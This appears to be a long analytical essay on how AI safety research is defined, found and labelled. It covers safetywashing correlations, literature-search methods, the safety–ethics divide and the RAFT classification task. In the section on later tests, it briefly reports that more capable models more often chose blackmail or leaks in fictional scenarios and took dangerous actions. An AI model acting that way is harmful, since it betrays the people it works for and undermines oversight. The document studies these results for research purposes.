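Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that their definition is so broad that it is trivial, and they answer with examples of research it excludes. Some philosophers study whether AI gives anyone illegitimate power, which is not naturally a question about harm. Others hold that people deserve an explanation of decisions about them even if the explanation prevents no harm. The definition also mostly excludes work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed and hopeful work on what AI could add to human life, such as new forms of political representation.

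These examples show that the definition excludes something, but they all come from ethics and political theory. Technical research is a bigger problem. Suppose a paper makes a cancer-detection program more accurate, so that it misses fewer tumours. A missed tumour is arguably a harm from deploying the program. If so, much ordinary research on accuracy in medicine, driving and aviation is AI safety research. The Observatory avoids this result by excluding general gains in accuracy. The only word in the Safety Conception that could exclude such research is "aimed", and the developers of a cancer detector certainly aim to miss fewer tumours.

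The word also makes classification depend on motives again, though in a milder form than in Riedel and Deibel's test. A classifier only has to determine whether a paper's purpose is to reduce some harm from AI, and many abstracts state that purpose.

### Measuring the line between safety and capabilities

A paper's topic doesn't show whether the work improves safety or general ability, since much work improves both. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) described making AI safer as partly a matter of improving the balance between safety and general capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that balance in *Safetywashing*. They define AI safety, within machine learning, as a set of research goals that experiments can separate from general progress in capabilities. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

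Ren and colleagues distrust verbal arguments about whether research counts as safety or capabilities work. For most of the areas they study, they list plausible arguments on both sides. Improving robustness might seem to be safety work because it doesn't make a model smarter, just as learning to resist poison doesn't make a person smarter, or capabilities work because self-driving cars need robustness before they can be sold widely. They also think that reputation often decides the label, so that papers from safety teams or famous safety researchers count as safety work by default.

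Their alternative uses benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary tests of ability. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests, including school mathematics and medical exam questions.
2. Rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The results form a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
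3. Find the set of weights along which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component, PC₁. Each model's capabilities score is its weighted total, B · PC₁.
4. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer. Then compare the two rankings.

Tests that separate the models well get more weight. If all 12 weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score √12, or about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 4.85, and the smallest Qwen-1.5 scored −7.56. The score alone captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

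Ren and colleagues compare the rankings with Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage and call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

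| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding American social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting prompts written to get round a model's refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
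| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, without doing any work specifically on safety.

The results often split a single topic. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, had a 97.9% correlation with that accuracy, while resistance to small, deliberate alterations had a correlation of −41.8%. Researchers call both "robustness", but only resistance to alterations is separate from ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' proof concerns deliberate alterations, so their topic counts as safety research by this measure.

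The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to its answers, about 70% of them are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts, but Ren and colleagues show that this score is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model always assigns 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

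Of the six kinds of paper in the earlier table, this approach supports counting work on adversarial images and most work on bias as safety research. It casts doubt on whether training from human feedback counts, at least when researchers judge the results by whether people prefer the answers. It doesn't help classify work on decision theory or licensing, which have no benchmarks.

### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

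Correlations across models don't show what caused the scores. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that presented the findings, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and so may have had more safety work done on them.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Five models, from least to most capable, score 21, 20, 60, 62 and 61 on a safety benchmark. Developers gave special safety training only to the last three, which are the newest. The squared differences between the models' capability and safety ranks sum to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. By Ren and colleagues' standard the benchmark looks like a test of capabilities, although the training caused nearly all of the improvement. One of the post's authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and that they depend on the choice of models and ability tests.

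A deeper problem with using the measure to classify research is that successful work can stop counting as safety research. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities, so that each more powerful model is also safer. If researchers succeed and every developer adopts their method, the correlation rises, and the benchmark begins to look like one that only measures capabilities. Ren and colleagues conclude only that researchers should then move on to other problems. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that the earlier work wasn't safety research. The motivation test has a similar flaw, since papers on a problem stop counting once companies take it up.

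The measure also applies to benchmarks, not to papers. A researcher can improve one model's TruthfulQA score without changing its general ability. That would be a gain in truthfulness, even though the benchmark mostly tracks capabilities across models. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle, but reply that people soon forget restrictions on how a benchmark should be used. For example, one bias benchmark includes a set of questions only as a control, but Google DeepMind has still reported scores on them as a safety result.

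A low correlation with capabilities proves little either. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that a benchmark is good, and a benchmark that scored models at random would probably have one too. The measure is most useful as a warning. If a safety score rises and falls with general ability, the researchers should have to show what else they improved.

### Later tests on newer models

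Later studies support the claim that greater capability doesn't reliably make a model safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, was also one of the most likely to act dangerously.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, and compared it with behaviour:

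- Success at ordinary customer-service tasks had a correlation of +0.60 with capability.
- Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios had a correlation of −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse.
- Refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, had a correlation of +0.08.

When Wang and colleagues added models to reach about 40, the figure for blackmail and leaks moved to −0.16 and the figure for jailbreaks to +0.34, but the margins of error were so wide that neither change is certain. Smaller samples were even less reliable. With seven models, two of the safety benchmarks seemed to have a strong negative correlation (−0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is better than a sample of seven, but their percentages are probably less reliable than the decimal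 places suggest.

Wang and colleagues also found that the scoring formula can decide which side of the line a benchmark falls on. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and says whether each was unsafe. The official score is F1, and its correlation with MMLU was +0.76. When Wang and colleagues instead scored the same answers by the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless, the correlation fell to +0.16. F1 has a further weakness here. A share π of the records, 52.7%, are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

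F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 0.690

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which made some real distinction between safe and unsafe records.

AgentHarm has a different flaw. It measures how far an agent gets with harmful tasks, so a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have been cautious or just bad at the tasks.

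Researchers disagree about which tests measure capability. Ren and colleagues treated GPQA as a safety benchmark because its creators meant it for research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. They found that it had a 77.7% correlation with capabilities, and Wang and colleagues later used it as half of their measure of capability. Ren and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, as a test of alignment, while *PropensityBench* used it, under its newer name LMArena, as the measure of general capability.

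Even a safety score that is independent of capability may be a poor guide to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed rely on simple pass rates, which ignore how often a situation comes up and how bad the result would be. For instance, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Real users make hateful requests more often, and after adjusting for this, the review estimated that the model would comply with about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful requests in every 100,000 queries.

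### Scope statements from 2026

Two institutions published new statements of scope in 2026, both mainly about content. The Alignment Journal requires a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark in the paper. A theorem, a proof that some goal is impossible, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" would meet this standard. The journal welcomes decision theory and moral philosophy. If a paper introduces a benchmark or dataset, the editors will usually reject it without sending it to reviewers. For now they are also unlikely to consider work on governance, security engineering or how people interact with AI.

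The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Like the 2025 edition, it leaves out policy research. It deals mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, and so excludes self-driving cars. The 2025 edition grouped research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions have kept growing despite efforts to prevent them. Resilience work includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to find and patch weaknesses in critical software. The Observatory might well exclude some of this resilience work, because it usually leaves out AI tools that solve another field's safety problems, such as detecting intruders on a computer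 network.

| Paper | Alignment Journal | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| A defence against adversarial pictures | Only if it engages with theory | Probably out, as image classifiers are narrow systems |
| A method for reducing racial bias in hiring software | Probably out | Uncertain, depends on whether the software uses a general-purpose model |
| A method for keeping self-driving cars from hitting pedestrians | Probably out | Out |
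| A decision theory for AGI | In | Uncertain |
| A proposal for licensing developers of advanced AI | Unlikely for now | Out |
| A method for training AI from human feedback | Only if it engages with theory | In |

The journal's topics reflect what its first editors know about, and it expects those topics to change. The Singapore document lists priorities for technical research. Neither institution was trying to define the whole field, so using either scope as an inclusion rule would go beyond its intended purpose.

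Of the kinds of research compared here, policy research is the most likely to be left out. A licensing proposal clearly counts as AI safety research under the motivation test, which would classify it as meta safety, but it probably doesn't count under the Observatory's definition or either of the 2026 scopes. One reason to regret this comes from the Singapore document itself, which reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Policy research studies how to create such incentives.

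## Finding candidate papers

Riedel and Deibel kept the papers they rejected in their library, with a label, so anyone who disagrees with a rejection can see it and object. Readers can't see which papers the search missed. Every search excludes some papers from the field in this way before anyone reads them. People who look for safety research mostly ask organisations, search for keywords, follow citations or rely on experts, and each method misses different papers.

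### Asking organisations

For the 2020 database, Riedel and Deibel asked 17 organisations that focused at least partly on transformative AI to fill in missing papers, and almost all of them replied. They also took references from review articles and existing bibliographies. This gave them nearly complete coverage of the organisations' formal research since 2016, about 360 items. The database also had about 570 other items, including blog posts, older work and papers from elsewhere, but its coverage of these was patchy.

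The main gap was papers by researchers outside the 17 organisations. Riedel admitted to Steinhardt that he had no easy way to track these researchers and that this was "not fair". He and Deibel left the papers out of the statistics because they could find them only by searching through the literature and thought the results would be too uneven.

Steinhardt had complained that the database included AugMix but not Hendrycks's more cited robustness paper. The search may also explain this. DeepMind was one of the 17 organisations, so AugMix could turn up on a list that Riedel and Deibel checked. They would probably have found the other paper only if a review article cited it, and no inclusion rule can add a paper that the search missed.

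Asking organisations also works badly for recent papers, because managers can't list papers their researchers haven't yet reported to them. Review articles miss any work that appeared after them. Steinhardt suggested following citations and checking researchers' personal web pages. Riedel and Deibel had tried both, but found too few new papers per hour of work. Choosing which citations to follow also took technical expertise that neither had.

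### Keywords

A keyword search can find work by people the searcher has never heard of. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) used one to study Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wanted to help other funders avoid duplicating what companies already do. Their software searched a preprint server for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They also went through the companies' websites by hand, and ended up with 80 papers.

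The first version left out some relevant papers because of a coding error, which the team corrected in September 2024. Other papers were missing because of how the search was designed. A reader who knew DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, estimated that about half of it was missing. The team explained that most of the missing papers had neither a keyword in the title nor a link on the company's website. They declined to add these papers by hand because doing so would have been ad hoc and inconsistent across companies.

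That decision was reasonable, since adding only the papers that readers complained were missing would favour companies with attentive readers. But it meant that the counts depended partly on how each company ran its website. Anthropic's site listed some short research updates as papers, so the team counted them. The first-author rule also excluded work that company staff had written with a university student as first author, unless the company's website linked to it.

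These omissions matter most in the smallest categories. Delaney and colleagues named three approaches that might progress slowly without outside money: deliberately building misbehaving models to study (one paper), safety among several interacting AI systems (none) and designing systems to be safe from the start (two). Three more papers on these approaches would double their total, but three more on human feedback would hardly change that category's 31. Delaney and colleagues didn't base their recommendation on the counts alone, because they also considered whether companies had commercial reasons to do the work.

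Searching abstracts instead of titles finds more papers, but also more irrelevant ones. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reduced 37,260 abstracts on language processing to 1,089 by requiring at least two keywords in each. Annotators later read the titles and abstracts of 790 papers and found that 497, or 63%, focused on alignment. Requiring two keywords probably increased the share of relevant papers, but it excluded any paper whose abstract used only one.

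Measuring what a keyword search misses is harder. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested a list of 114 safety terms and another of 102 ethics terms on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The lists found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also matched 41% and 56% of papers that didn't belong. Roytburg and Miller took the test papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so recall is probably lower for papers with different vocabulary.

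They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which cut the 11,831 keyword matches to 6,442. This second filter improves precision, but it can't recover any of the roughly 90,000 papers that the keywords excluded.

### Citation clusters

Researchers who work on the same problem tend to cite the same papers, even if they describe the problem differently. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, relied on this to find work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which means having a system learn its goals from people. They used Georgetown's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters according to their citation links, and proceeded in four steps:

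1. They drew up keywords from three overviews of AI safety and the papers cited there. They left out terms that were too common elsewhere in machine learning, such as "distributional shift".
2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, including its most cited papers. This ruled out clusters on subjects such as spelling correction and health records, and left 13.
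4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster to estimate how many papers were relevant to safety. They dropped any cluster below 40%, which left eight.

The low threshold in the second step makes the method useful. If one paper in 20 uses the expected vocabulary, the searcher also looks at the other 19.

| Topic | Clusters kept | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
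|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 92% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 84% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 63–72% |

The shares are averages weighted by cluster size. Reward learning has a range because Toner and Acharya give two estimates for two of its clusters.

The method accepts or rejects whole clusters, so it keeps some irrelevant papers and loses some relevant ones. Roughly a sixth of the papers in the eight accepted clusters were irrelevant. The five clusters that failed the last step, all candidates for interpretability, were each 12 to 28% relevant. Multiplying those shares by the clusters' sizes gives about 530 relevant papers lost, compared with about 4,200 kept. Each share could be off by 10 percentage points, so the loss might be from 250 to 800.

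The search also missed a cluster of 1,268 papers that included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda. Toner and Acharya noticed the cluster while exploring the map and described it in an appendix. It had not met their criteria because it was not mainly technical research on one of their three topics. They estimated that 41% of it was relevant, just enough to pass the last step.

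Clusters are also hard to reproduce. The Map of Science regroups papers as new citations arrive, and a major update in 2021 replaced all eight clusters before the study came out. Toner and Acharya listed the closest new equivalents, but repeating such a search exactly requires a saved copy of the map.

Searching with different terms leads to different clusters. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Who cares about trust?* describes how Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco searched the same map using terms for "trustworthy AI" from a framework by the US standards agency NIST. They required at least 25% of a cluster's articles to match, and found 18 clusters with 29,858 articles from five years. The Observatory's own classifier had found about 30,000 English-language articles on AI safety over a similar period. The Observatory cautions that the two definitions only partly overlap, so the similar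 totals don't mean that both searches found the same papers.

The choice of starting papers matters just as much when someone follows citations by hand. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 papers to describe the dominant approach to values in AI research. It started from four highly cited papers, all closely connected to training AI on human preferences. A search starting from four decision theory papers might well have found a different dominant approach.

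### Expert curation

Specialists can recognise relevant work that uses unusual vocabulary or appears only in a blog post. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* relies heavily on them. According to its methods page, *Methodology*, the reviewers collected every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and everything by about 120 safety researchers. They added forum posts, other people's reading lists, conference pages and a year of posts on Twitter. They chose roughly 800 of about 3,300 candidate links and sorted them into about 70 research agendas. They then asked ten friends in the field to read the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

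Expertise helps in choosing search terms. For example, some academics say "steerability" where others say "alignment", and only somebody who knows this would think to search for "steerability".

However, a list of 120 known researchers has a similar weakness to a list of 17 organisations. To be found, a newcomer has to use one of the three search terms, post on the right forum or catch somebody's attention. The reviewers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", and warn that a paper's absence is not strong evidence that it is irrelevant. They also searched more thoroughly in 2025 than in earlier years, so the rise from about 300 links in 2024 is not due only to growth in the field.

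Software helped the reviewers less than they had hoped. Automated scraping missed many papers, and a language model that sorted the links systematically left out some kinds of work. So the reviewers told the model to filter cautiously and went through the remaining links by hand. Some errors still got through, and one research group found that the entry on its own work had correct links but invented titles.

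### How searches separate safety from ethics

AI ethics research deals mainly with bias, accountability and other current effects of AI on people. Comparing it with safety research requires a separate search for each field, and any difference between the searches can look like a difference between the fields.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, wanted to know whether safety research is mainly about existential risk, as many people assume. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that matched three sets of terms in the title, abstract or keywords:

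- a term for AI or machine learning;
- "safe", "robust" or "align", with any ending;
- a term for some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "deploy" or "delete".

The search returned 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. Screening cut the total to 383. To pass, a paper had to state a clear need for safe AI as part of its motivation and offer lessons beyond one narrow application.

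The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, for example by studying classifiers that still work when some training labels are wrong. Other large groups covered monitoring and systems with badly specified requirements. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering and should welcome people with many different motivations.

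The search supports part of that conclusion. It found hundreds of papers on the safety of present systems, which refutes the claim that the field is only about existential risk. It is much weaker evidence of what proportion of the field those papers make up. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate outliers, so a search for that word will find many papers about outliers. Much of the work on existential risk appears as preprints or on forums such as LessWrong. The search covered few preprints and no forums, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

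In a second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI ethics and AI safety directly, using 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were everything published since 2018 at the two main ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety had no equivalent conferences, so they combined the 383 papers from their earlier study with 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other groups and from individual researchers. One of them then labelled each paper twice from its title and abstract, first with categories from the paper's own field and then with categories from both fields.

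The ethics papers dealt mostly with discrimination, and their research often involved the people affected. The safety papers almost never did this. They concentrated on technical failures, and only they studied methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. But the two groups shared many concerns, including unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Both also explored ways to learn what people value.

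The differences are less certain than the overlap, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded safety papers tied to a particular application, such as electricity grids, but kept every ethics paper from the two conferences. This alone could make ethics research look more concerned with concrete settings than safety research. They would also have included a laboratory's paper on biased hiring software in the safety collection only if they judged it to be about safety. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety" too, a newer area that combines social science with safety research. Including it would probably have narrowed the gap.

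Those choices all reduce the overlap between the two collections, so the overlap that remains is fairly convincing. But it doesn't show that researchers in the two fields want the same things. In ethics, an explanation often helps a person challenge a decision, while in safety it more often helps an engineer prevent a failure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two collections had become more similar over time, mostly because safety papers had moved towards ethics. They suggest that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. A change in their sources could also have contributed, because the search behind the 383 papers ended in November 2023 and later safety papers came only from the laboratories, groups and individuals on their list.

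### Do the two communities work together?

Co-authorship should be better evidence of a divide, because two people either wrote a paper together or didn't. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across the 6,442 papers in their dataset, which came from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, and describe the divide as structural.

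The collaborations are facts, but keywords decide which community each person belongs to. Roytburg and Miller gave every paper the score

s = safety keywords found / (safety keywords found + ethics keywords found)

A paper with a score of 1 is purely safety, a paper with a score of 0 is purely ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Each author then gets a score, calculated in the same way from all their papers. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper on explaining loan decisions to applicants would count as purely safety if "explainability" were its only match, and as purely ethics if it used "transparency" instead.

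Other figures in the study make the divide look less sharp. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. That overstates how many people work in both fields, since one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed, but it still suggests some overlap. Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. For pairs with one author from each field, the share was 16.9%, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. It was 23.6% for two safety authors but only 15.0% for two ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

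Cooperation between the fields also does not depend unusually heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with very many others.

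Terminology varies with the audience. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, found that the company used the language of ethics mostly in academic and collaborative work, and wrote about "safety" for wider audiences. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* was one of the texts that mentioned ethics most often. A keyword search could assign the same organisation to different fields depending on which documents the search covered.

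In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that ethics and safety are overlapping communities and that dividing people into two camps is a mistake. The evidence mostly supports this. The fields are probably somewhat separate, because cross-field pairs are harder to connect than random labels would predict, and the two ethics conferences have a distinct set of concerns. But 83.1% is not a reliable measure of that separation. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that dividing the fields differently could give different results. A simple test would be to remove terms that both fields use, such as "interpretability" and "transparency", from the word lists and recalculate the figure. If it fell sharply, the word lists would account for much of the gap.

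### A combined search

Using several search methods helps because each misses different papers. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, checked the bibliographies of the papers it had already found. This turned up 75 more papers worth inspecting, of which 44 were relevant. The review stopped after one round to keep the work manageable, so a second round might have found more.

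A careful search for safety papers could go as follows:

1. Write the inclusion rule first. Set aside some papers that clearly meet it, chosen by people who will not help write the search terms.
2. Search by keyword, in both titles and abstracts, and include terms from neighbouring fields. Save the exact query, the date and the full results.
3. Find the citation clusters that contain the matches, and sample the papers in them that have no keyword. Save a copy of the clusters.
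4. Ask organisations for their lists, and ask specialists for work by people outside those organisations.
5. Merge the results, but record every method that found each paper.
6. Apply the inclusion rule without looking at which method found a paper or where its authors work.
7. Check the bibliographies of the accepted papers, and repeat until a round adds very little.
8. Publish, for each method, the number of candidates, the number accepted and the number that no other method found. Report how many of the papers set aside in the first step the search recovered.

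Hiding affiliations in the sixth step reduces the influence of an organisation's reputation. The next team can use the numbers from the last step to decide which methods are worth the effort. Riedel and Deibel's judgement that citation trails took too long would be more useful to others if they had recorded the hours spent and the papers found.

Keeping the methods separate also allows a rough estimate of what they all missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ relevant papers, and m papers appear in both, the estimated total is

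N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose organisations supply 90 relevant papers, a keyword search finds 160, and 48 papers appear in both sets. The searchers have 202 different papers, but the estimated total is 90 × 160 / 48 = 300, so about 98 are still missing.

The formula assumes that a paper found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. Literature searches usually violate this assumption, because papers from well-known safety groups tend both to appear on organisations' lists and to use the standard vocabulary. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In this example, more than 98 papers would probably be missing, many of them by unaffiliated researchers who describe their work in other terms.

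## Labelling papers from titles and abstracts

A search can return thousands of candidate papers. Someone then has to decide, usually from titles and abstracts, which of them meet the inclusion rule, and some teams now use a program for this. The 2020 database is a good test of these programs because it contains rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

### The RAFT task

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) contains 11 classification tasks that people would otherwise give to research assistants, such as sorting bank customers' questions and spotting unfair clauses in terms of service. One task uses the database of Riedel, a co-author of the paper. The labeller sees a paper's title, abstract, web address, year, item type, authors and venue, and labels it "TAI safety research" or "not TAI safety research" (TAI stands for transformative AI). The instructions are the database's own inclusion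 rule, which is built around the motivation test.

Alex and colleagues released 50 labelled records as examples and asked for labels on another 1,639. In their experience, 50 was about as many as people would label by hand for a job of that size. They drew the examples at random, and 28 of the 50 are positive.

Some records are easy to label. "Malign generalization without internal search" is a 2020 post by Matthew Barnett on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Instead of an abstract, the record has the opening of the post, cut off mid-sentence. It is still clearly about how an AI system could turn out to be dangerous, so the label is positive.

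"Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves" is a 2017 article in *The New York Times*. Its one-sentence abstract describes researchers trying to lower the risks of AI, so anyone who judged by subject would include it. It is labelled negative because the rule only covers work written for researchers. The item type ("newspaper article") and the venue show that it wasn't written for them, but the abstract doesn't.

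Ten of the 50 records have no abstract, and five of those are positive. One is Robin Hanson's "Economics of the singularity" (2008), which appeared in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers. The record lists it as a journal article, so a labeller who relied on the item type would not notice that its audience is also debatable. Another is Stuart Russell's "Learning agents for uncertain environments" (1998), a title that would suit hundreds of ordinary machine learning papers. A labeller who knows Russell's later work on machines that learn human preferences will probably guess "yes", but other labellers have almost no evidence to judge it by.

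The most doubtful label is the positive one on Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's "How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?" (2005). The paper is about disasters that destroy planets, and its abstract doesn't mention AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Existential Risk and Growth" (2020) has a negative label, although its abstract lists "artificial intelligence run amok" among the dangers. It is hard to read the rule in a way that gives both results. The negative label is defensible because AI is only one of several dangers in Aschenbrenner's paper, but the positive one looks like a mistake.

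Riedel and Deibel had warned of such mistakes. For two of the other tasks in RAFT, three contractors labelled each record and the majority decided. The documentation for Riedel and Deibel's labels doesn't mention a vote or how often the two agreed. Labelling errors make a score a less reliable measure of how well someone applied the rule. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a reader who applied the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on one record in 20, and a program that had learned to make the same errors could score higher.

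### The 2021 scores

Alex and colleagues scored each labeller by macro-averaged F1. Crowdworkers scored 0.609. GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models, scored 0.656. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many small decision trees based on counts of words and phrases, scored 0.556. Always guessing the same class scored 0.344.

That last figure reveals how the test set divides. Suppose a program gives every record the same label, and the label is right for a share p of them. For that class, precision is p and recall is 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For the other class, F1 is zero. The macro-average is half the sum:

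p / (1 + p) = 0.344, so p = 0.344 / 0.656 = 0.524

The guessed class therefore made up about 52% of the 1,639 test records, or about 860. It was very probably "TAI safety research", the more common label among the 50 examples.

An even split makes the task different from searching the whole literature, where safety papers are rare. Suppose a labeller accepts 80% of the papers that belong and 20% of those that don't. If 52% of the papers belong, the labeller's precision is 81%. If only 4% belong, its precision is 14%, because the papers that don't belong far outnumber those that do. A good score on RAFT therefore doesn't show that a program could pick safety papers out of everything published at a large conference.

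Alex and colleagues recruited the crowdworkers through a commercial platform. Candidates first labelled up to 20 of the example records, with the other 30 as a guide, and those who did at least as well as the median went on to the main task. Five workers then labelled each of 100 records chosen at random from the test set, and the most common answer became the crowd's label. The workers had the same instructions and 50 examples as the programs, and they could search the internet. If the instructions and examples seemed to conflict, they were to follow the examples. Following the examples is a sensible way to predict Riedel and Deibel's labels, but it also means copying any mistakes in them.

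GPT-3 scored 0.047 higher than the crowd, but that gap is too small to establish that it was better, because with only 100 records the crowd's score could easily be off by 0.10 in either direction. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.612, almost the same as the crowd. The crowdworkers were not experts, though Alex and colleagues classed the task as one that needs specialist knowledge, and they invited others to collect a stronger human baseline. Without one, we can't tell whether GPT-3's score of 0.656 was close to what a safety researcher would achieve or far below it.

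### Why similar examples helped GPT-3

To label a record, the program gave GPT-3 a text containing instructions, some labelled examples and the record itself, then compared how likely GPT-3 was to continue with the first word of each label. Everything had to fit into 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alex and colleagues gave the record a quarter of the space left after the instructions and divided the rest equally among the examples. If the instructions took up 448 tokens, the record would get 400 and each of 20 examples would get 60, which is enough for a title and perhaps two sentences of an abstract.

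To choose their settings, Alex and colleagues held back each of the 50 labelled records in turn and had GPT-3 label it using examples from the others. GPT-3 scored 0.480 with 20 examples picked at random and 0.696 with the 20 most similar to the held-back record.

A likely reason is that the motivation test divides papers within a subject as well as between subjects. Someone labelling a paper on robots that learn to walk gets little help from an example about evolutionary biology, and much more from other papers on robots and game-playing agents, which show how Riedel and Deibel usually labelled that kind of work. GPT-3 could then do fairly well by giving a paper the same label as similar papers.

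The written rule seems to have helped GPT-3 much less than the examples did, and GPT-3 may not have learned the rule at all. With random examples, replacing the full instructions with just a list of the two labels lowered the score only from 0.480 to 0.462. With the instructions and no examples, GPT-3 scored 0.362 on the test set, hardly better than always guessing one class.

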